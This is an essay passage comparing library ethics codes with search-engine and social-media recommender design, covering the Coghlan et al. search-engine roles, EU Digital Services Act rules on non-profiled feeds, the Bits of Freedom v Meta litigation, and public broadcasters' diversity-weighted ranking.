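The most developed account of the librarian as a model for a large information system concerns web search. In *Control Search Rankings, Control the World*, the Melbourne researchers Coghlan, Chia, Scholer and Spina ask what an ethically good search engine would do. They adapt a method from medical ethics that compares doctors who only state the facts with doctors who steer patients towards a treatment. They describe four roles for a search engine, ordered from least to most intervention.

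| Role | What the user gets | Existing technique |
|---|---|---|
| Customer Servant | Whatever matches the words of the query | Boolean search (pet AND food NOT fish) |
| Librarian | What the user is really looking for, without judgement | Ranking by past clicks, location or search history |
| Journalist | The same, plus a basic and balanced grasp of the facts | Bing's answers with several perspectives on sensitive topics |
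| Teacher | Correct and thorough information, whatever the user wanted | Editors fix the top result or remove pages |

The Librarian supplies false material to people who want it. If a borrower likes conspiracy theories about moon landings, the Librarian recommends more of them. The only possible exception is illegal material. Coghlan and colleagues acknowledge that real librarians sometimes try to sway readers and also decide what enters the library.

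The paper's Librarian may also draw on a borrower's loan history, which many real libraries delete to protect patrons. The paper explicitly leaves user privacy aside. But it lists clarifying questions as a technique suited to the role, and a search engine that asked questions and then discarded the answers would be closer to a readers' advisor, though slower to use.

Coghlan and colleagues think conventional search engines already act as Librarians for most queries. They expect chatbots to move search towards the Teacher role, because a chatbot gives one answer instead of a list and leaves out most of what it could have included. The library research assistant that returned errors for "Tulsa race massacre" was a crude example of such omission.

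### A false claim about vaccines

Coghlan and colleagues test the roles on examples from the COVID-19 pandemic, including a search for "COVID-19 vaccination alters DNA in humans". A Customer Servant would return pages containing those words, whether they made the claim or refuted it. A Librarian would use other evidence to infer what the user wanted, and supply pages supporting the claim if she seemed to want them. A Journalist would move some accurate pages above the ones supporting the claim. A Teacher would fill the first few pages of results with expert material on vaccines and the origins of the rumour, and might hide the false pages.

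Respect for people's choices is a reason to prefer the Librarian to the Customer Servant, because users often don't know which words to type. Someone who needs a vaccination might search for "closest vaccine centre" or "open covid clinic", and a system that only matched words could return quite different results for the two searches.

The argument for going further rests on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows society to restrict a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. COVID-19 was contagious, so even a few misinformed people could endanger many. Coghlan and colleagues do not settle on one role, but they find the Journalist's intervention easier to defend than the Teacher's. They call the Teacher's disproportionate because people could protect themselves and others without learning the history of virology.

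There are also good objections to the Journalist. Some people read conspiracy theories out of curiosity or to debunk them, and demoting those pages hinders them without protecting anyone. False claims about history and politics also do harm, so the exception for a pandemic could grow to cover much of what people search for. Any automatic method will also demote some accurate pages by mistake, a particular risk in 2020, when reliable knowledge often arrived late and sometimes corrected earlier advice.

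Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its news feed around the 2020 American election to slow inflammatory and misleading posts, according to DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (2026), which calls the episode a precedent that lacked transparency. IFLA's clause on published policies would have allowed the changes but required Facebook to explain them.

The librarians' codes do not clearly support the Librarian either. Under ALA's code, responses should be accurate as well as unbiased. If a patron asks whether vaccines alter DNA, a librarian should answer accurately, and if she asks for a particular book that claims they do, the librarian should fetch it, but a search engine receives the same few words in both cases.

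### Five differences between libraries and platforms

A librarian can hand over a book without judging the request partly because a colleague judged the book before buying it. On a platform with open uploads, nobody has judged the items beforehand. If spam made up 30 per cent of uploads, a rule that guaranteed every category half its proportional share of exposure would give spam 15 per cent of the recommendations. The best reply is that platforms also select. Coghlan and colleagues describe spam filtering as a special case of censorship, which search engines justify by saying that spam has no value to users. A platform could treat whatever passes its filters as its collection. But its guaranteed minimum would then protect anything that broke no rule, whereas a library's protects books that somebody chose for a reason. Netflix, which licenses or commissions its films, is closer to a library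 in this respect than YouTube is.

Advertising creates a second difficulty, because more viewing time means more advertisements. Internal documents described in Knight Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) suggest how this affects design. TikTok's leadership at first required that new tools for limiting screen time reduce usage by no more than 5 per cent. A defender of the codes can reply that publicly funded libraries face a similar temptation, since they cite circulation when they ask for funds, and that subscription services do not earn more from every extra minute. Both points are fair, but a library does not lose income as soon as lending falls, whereas a service funded by advertising does when viewing falls.

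People also use libraries and feeds differently. Most of the library users Björneborn interviewed had come with a goal, while someone scrolling through a feed usually hasn't asked for anything. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) notes that stating preferences takes effort, which suits entertainment poorly, and that users may not be able to say what they want. Without a request, a system in the Librarian's role has little but users' behaviour to go on and may end up ranking by engagement again. But library browsers don't make requests either, and open shelves serve them well. A platform could also make its lists finite, as shelves are.

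The fourth difference is that creators respond to ranking. Changing a library's formula will not alter the text of Octavia Butler's *Dawn*, published in 1987. Web publishers, by contrast, support an industry that works to raise their pages in search results, and some use hidden text or buy links. If a video platform reserved places for little-watched videos, an uploader could post the same clip fifty times so that each copy had few views. Publishing the ranking rule, as IFLA's code implies a platform should, would make this easier. However, secrecy has not prevented such tactics, since the industry developed around search engines that keep their formulas private. A platform could publish its aims and weights while withholding the details of how it detects spam.

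Finally, many posts are about living people who are neither the author nor the reader. The codes protect a patron's right to read and to keep her reading private, but they offer little to a woman whose address a stranger has posted. Biographies and newspapers in libraries can also hurt people, but an editor has usually checked them. A platform can forbid threats and the publication of private addresses without breaking a rule on viewpoint, because such a ban applies whatever the poster's politics. The thread mocking a novelist is a less clear case, because one moderator might consider it criticism and another harassment.

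### Which clauses a platform could adopt

These differences affect some clauses much more than others.

| Library requirement | What a platform would need | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Published ranking rules | Nothing new | X already publishes its weights |
| Regular audits | Nothing new | EU law already requires them of the largest platforms |
| A route without personalization | Nothing new | EU law requires an option without profiling |
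| Staff keep their convictions out of the weights | Nothing new | It costs no revenue |
| No lower ranking for a viewpoint | Nothing new for the formula | Clicks can still carry viewpoint indirectly |
| No paid placement | Another business model | Advertisers pay for the service |
| Deletion of records after use | Another business model | Personalized feeds and targeted advertising use them |
| Material presenting all points of view | A selected collection | Nobody acquires the posts |
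| Minimum exposure for each part of the collection | A selected collection | Uploaders can flood any category |
| Balance measured against the collection | A selected collection | The mix of uploads is not anyone's judgement |

A platform could adopt weaker versions of some of these sooner. For example, it could label advertisements and keep them out of the main ranking, or delete viewing records after a month. The first five rows mostly require disclosure, supervision or an alternative route, so a platform could meet them and still maximize engagement in its main feed.

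A library might get further by ranking a platform's posts itself. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* observes that platforms have little incentive to adopt other objectives, so researchers usually re-rank feeds on the user's device. A newer approach lets users have people or communities they trust rank their feeds. Bluesky allows outsiders to build feeds, so librarians there could choose the accounts and topics and rank the posts without advertising. This would restore a selected collection, but only for people who sought out the feed.

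### The European right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes some similar requirements law. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, where they offer several options, to let users switch between them easily. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with more than 45 million users in the EU, to always offer an option that does not use profiling. ALA's guidance likewise asks libraries to keep non-personalized ways to find material, but a library's catalogue search lets patrons look for something, while a platform's alternative may be just another feed.

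Whether such an option is useful depends on how a company builds it. Meta offered a chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, but the apps returned to the profiled feed after a user closed them, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The campaign network European Digital Rights says in *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit* that people who chose the chronological feed also lost direct access to features such as private messages.

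Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued Meta, and on October 2, 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ordered the company to remember each user's choice of recommender and to make the option easy to find. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design* that the judges considered the freedom to choose a recommender fundamental to the "freedom of information gathering". This view comes close to the librarians' idea of intellectual freedom.

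Meta made the changes for Dutch users in January 2026. On appeal, it stopped contesting the finding that it had broken the law, though it said it would contest the finding in separate proceedings. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million (*Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, 2026). At €100,000 a day, Meta would now reach the limit after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50. Bits of Freedom had asked for a limit of €100 million. In May, the group reported that Meta had gone to the Dutch Supreme Court. The same month, Ireland's media regulator opened two investigations into whether Facebook and Instagram steer people away from the alternative (Coimisiún na Meán, *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram*, 2026). The regulator can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of turnover.

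EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) concerns YouTube's option to get recommendations without profiling. To use it, a user has to switch off her viewing history, which takes at least five steps on the website and seven in the Android app. None of the menus mentions the option. Once the history is off, her landing page is blank except for a prompt to turn it back on, which takes two clicks. EDRi is a party to the dispute, but it documented each step with screenshots.

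In place of a personalized feed, TikTok shows popular videos from the user's area and the rest of the world, according to Digital Watch's *TikTok adapts to EU regulations*. This protects privacy better but adds to popularity bias. EDRi's suggestion that YouTube could show its most-watched videos has the same drawback. A platform can therefore comply with Article 38 without promoting neglected work.

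The DSA also requires outside audits, but these have proved a weak check. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors at EY found the choice of feed on Facebook and Instagram "directly and easily accessible", a test the Amsterdam court said Meta had failed. TikTok's auditors at KPMG said they lacked the evidence to determine whether its options had worked properly throughout the period. Libraries that adopt ALA's advice on audits could have the same problem unless they first define what counts as a pass.

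### How many people would switch

The number of people who use these alternatives is unknown. Fabbri reports that in August 2025 the European Commission was still looking for outside experts to help it learn how often users switch to a feed without profiling.

Surveys give only a rough idea of how many people would turn personalization off. In *Contesting personalized recommender systems* (2024), about 20 per cent of 6,217 people in six countries said they would opt out of personalized recommendations. Germany was the only EU country among the six, and people who say they would opt out may not go on to find the setting. *Poll Shows 61% of EU Citizens Want Social Media Behavioural Profiling-based Recommender Systems Turned Off*, from the campaign group People vs Big Tech, reports a YouGov poll of 4,182 adults. The group's definition of profiling mentioned monitoring people's activity across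 the internet to keep them on the platform longer, which probably encouraged that answer. People who want platforms to turn profiling off may also not be willing to do it themselves.

Evidence on other settings suggests that actual use could be much lower. According to the Knight Georgetown Institute, Meta correctly predicted that 99 per cent of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. In WIK's *Consumer experiences with DSA-related settings and handling problematic content*, a survey of 3,252 people in Germany, some did not know that certain settings existed, and many abandoned changes that seemed likely to have far-reaching consequences. YouTube's warning that switching off history may limit services across Google could put such people off.

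Even users who try to correct a personalized feed may struggle. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) audited TikTok in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* and found that marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to reduce unwanted content, but that the button was hard to find in the interface.

The default setting matters more than whether users can change it. A library that deletes loan records unless a patron asks it to keep them protects people who never open the settings. The DSA permits the opposite default, in which profiling continues until the user turns it off. EDRi argues that the law, read as a whole, supports turning profiling off by default, but concedes that the text does not directly require this.

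European regulators have begun to examine the design of the main feed as well. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, though it does not use the term "addictive design" (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Under that requirement, the European Commission reached preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026 and against Meta in July. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalized recommendations among the features at issue. In November, the Commission also criticized TikTok's feed for leading users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including some about sadness and body image.

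If the Commission confirms these findings, it could push platforms to change how they rank posts, which the right to an alternative feed does not do. The legal duty is still to reduce harm, and it doesn't specify what a good list would contain. Knight Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found that companies' risk assessments and audits reported few specific measurements.

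### Public broadcasters as a middle case

Public broadcasters have more in common with libraries. Their editors select the programmes, public money often pays for them, and many have a legal duty to offer diverse content. But their apps compete with Netflix and YouTube for viewers' time. *Diversity of What?* notes that the duty can conflict with recommenders' usual purpose of increasing consumption, and that few media organizations have managed to build diversity into a working system as a value in its own right.

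The Dutch public broadcaster has tried this with its survey-based "public value score". Suppose it combined that score with predicted interest in a weighted sum. A documentary scores 0.8 for public value and 0.3 for a viewer's interest, while a quiz show scores 0.3 and 0.7. If public value has a weight of 40 per cent, the quiz show ranks higher, by 0.54 to 0.50. At 50 per cent, the documentary ranks higher, by 0.55 to 0.50. The broadcaster's public mission justifies including the score but does not determine its weight, so the broadcaster must choose the weight, just as a library must choose how much to value surprise.

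This example supports part of the case for applying the codes outside libraries. It shows that another kind of organization can put a public value into its ranking objective when its mission requires one, and can ask its audience for evidence besides clicks. It is weaker support for applying the codes to X or TikTok, because a broadcaster doesn't have to rank millions of uploads from strangers.

Public ownership carries the risk that a government will use a recommender to influence the public, as Coghlan and colleagues warn it could with a state-run search engine. Public libraries are not immune to political interference either. In Llano County, officials ordered books removed. *Diversity in News Recommendations* (2020) describes how democracies have built institutions that promote diversity while keeping the media independent. It proposes giving public service media a mandate to develop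 and share recommenders, which could let smaller organizations use a system designed around public values without building one. It also gives reason to doubt that rules written for broadcasters can secure diversity when their programmes are only one source among many.
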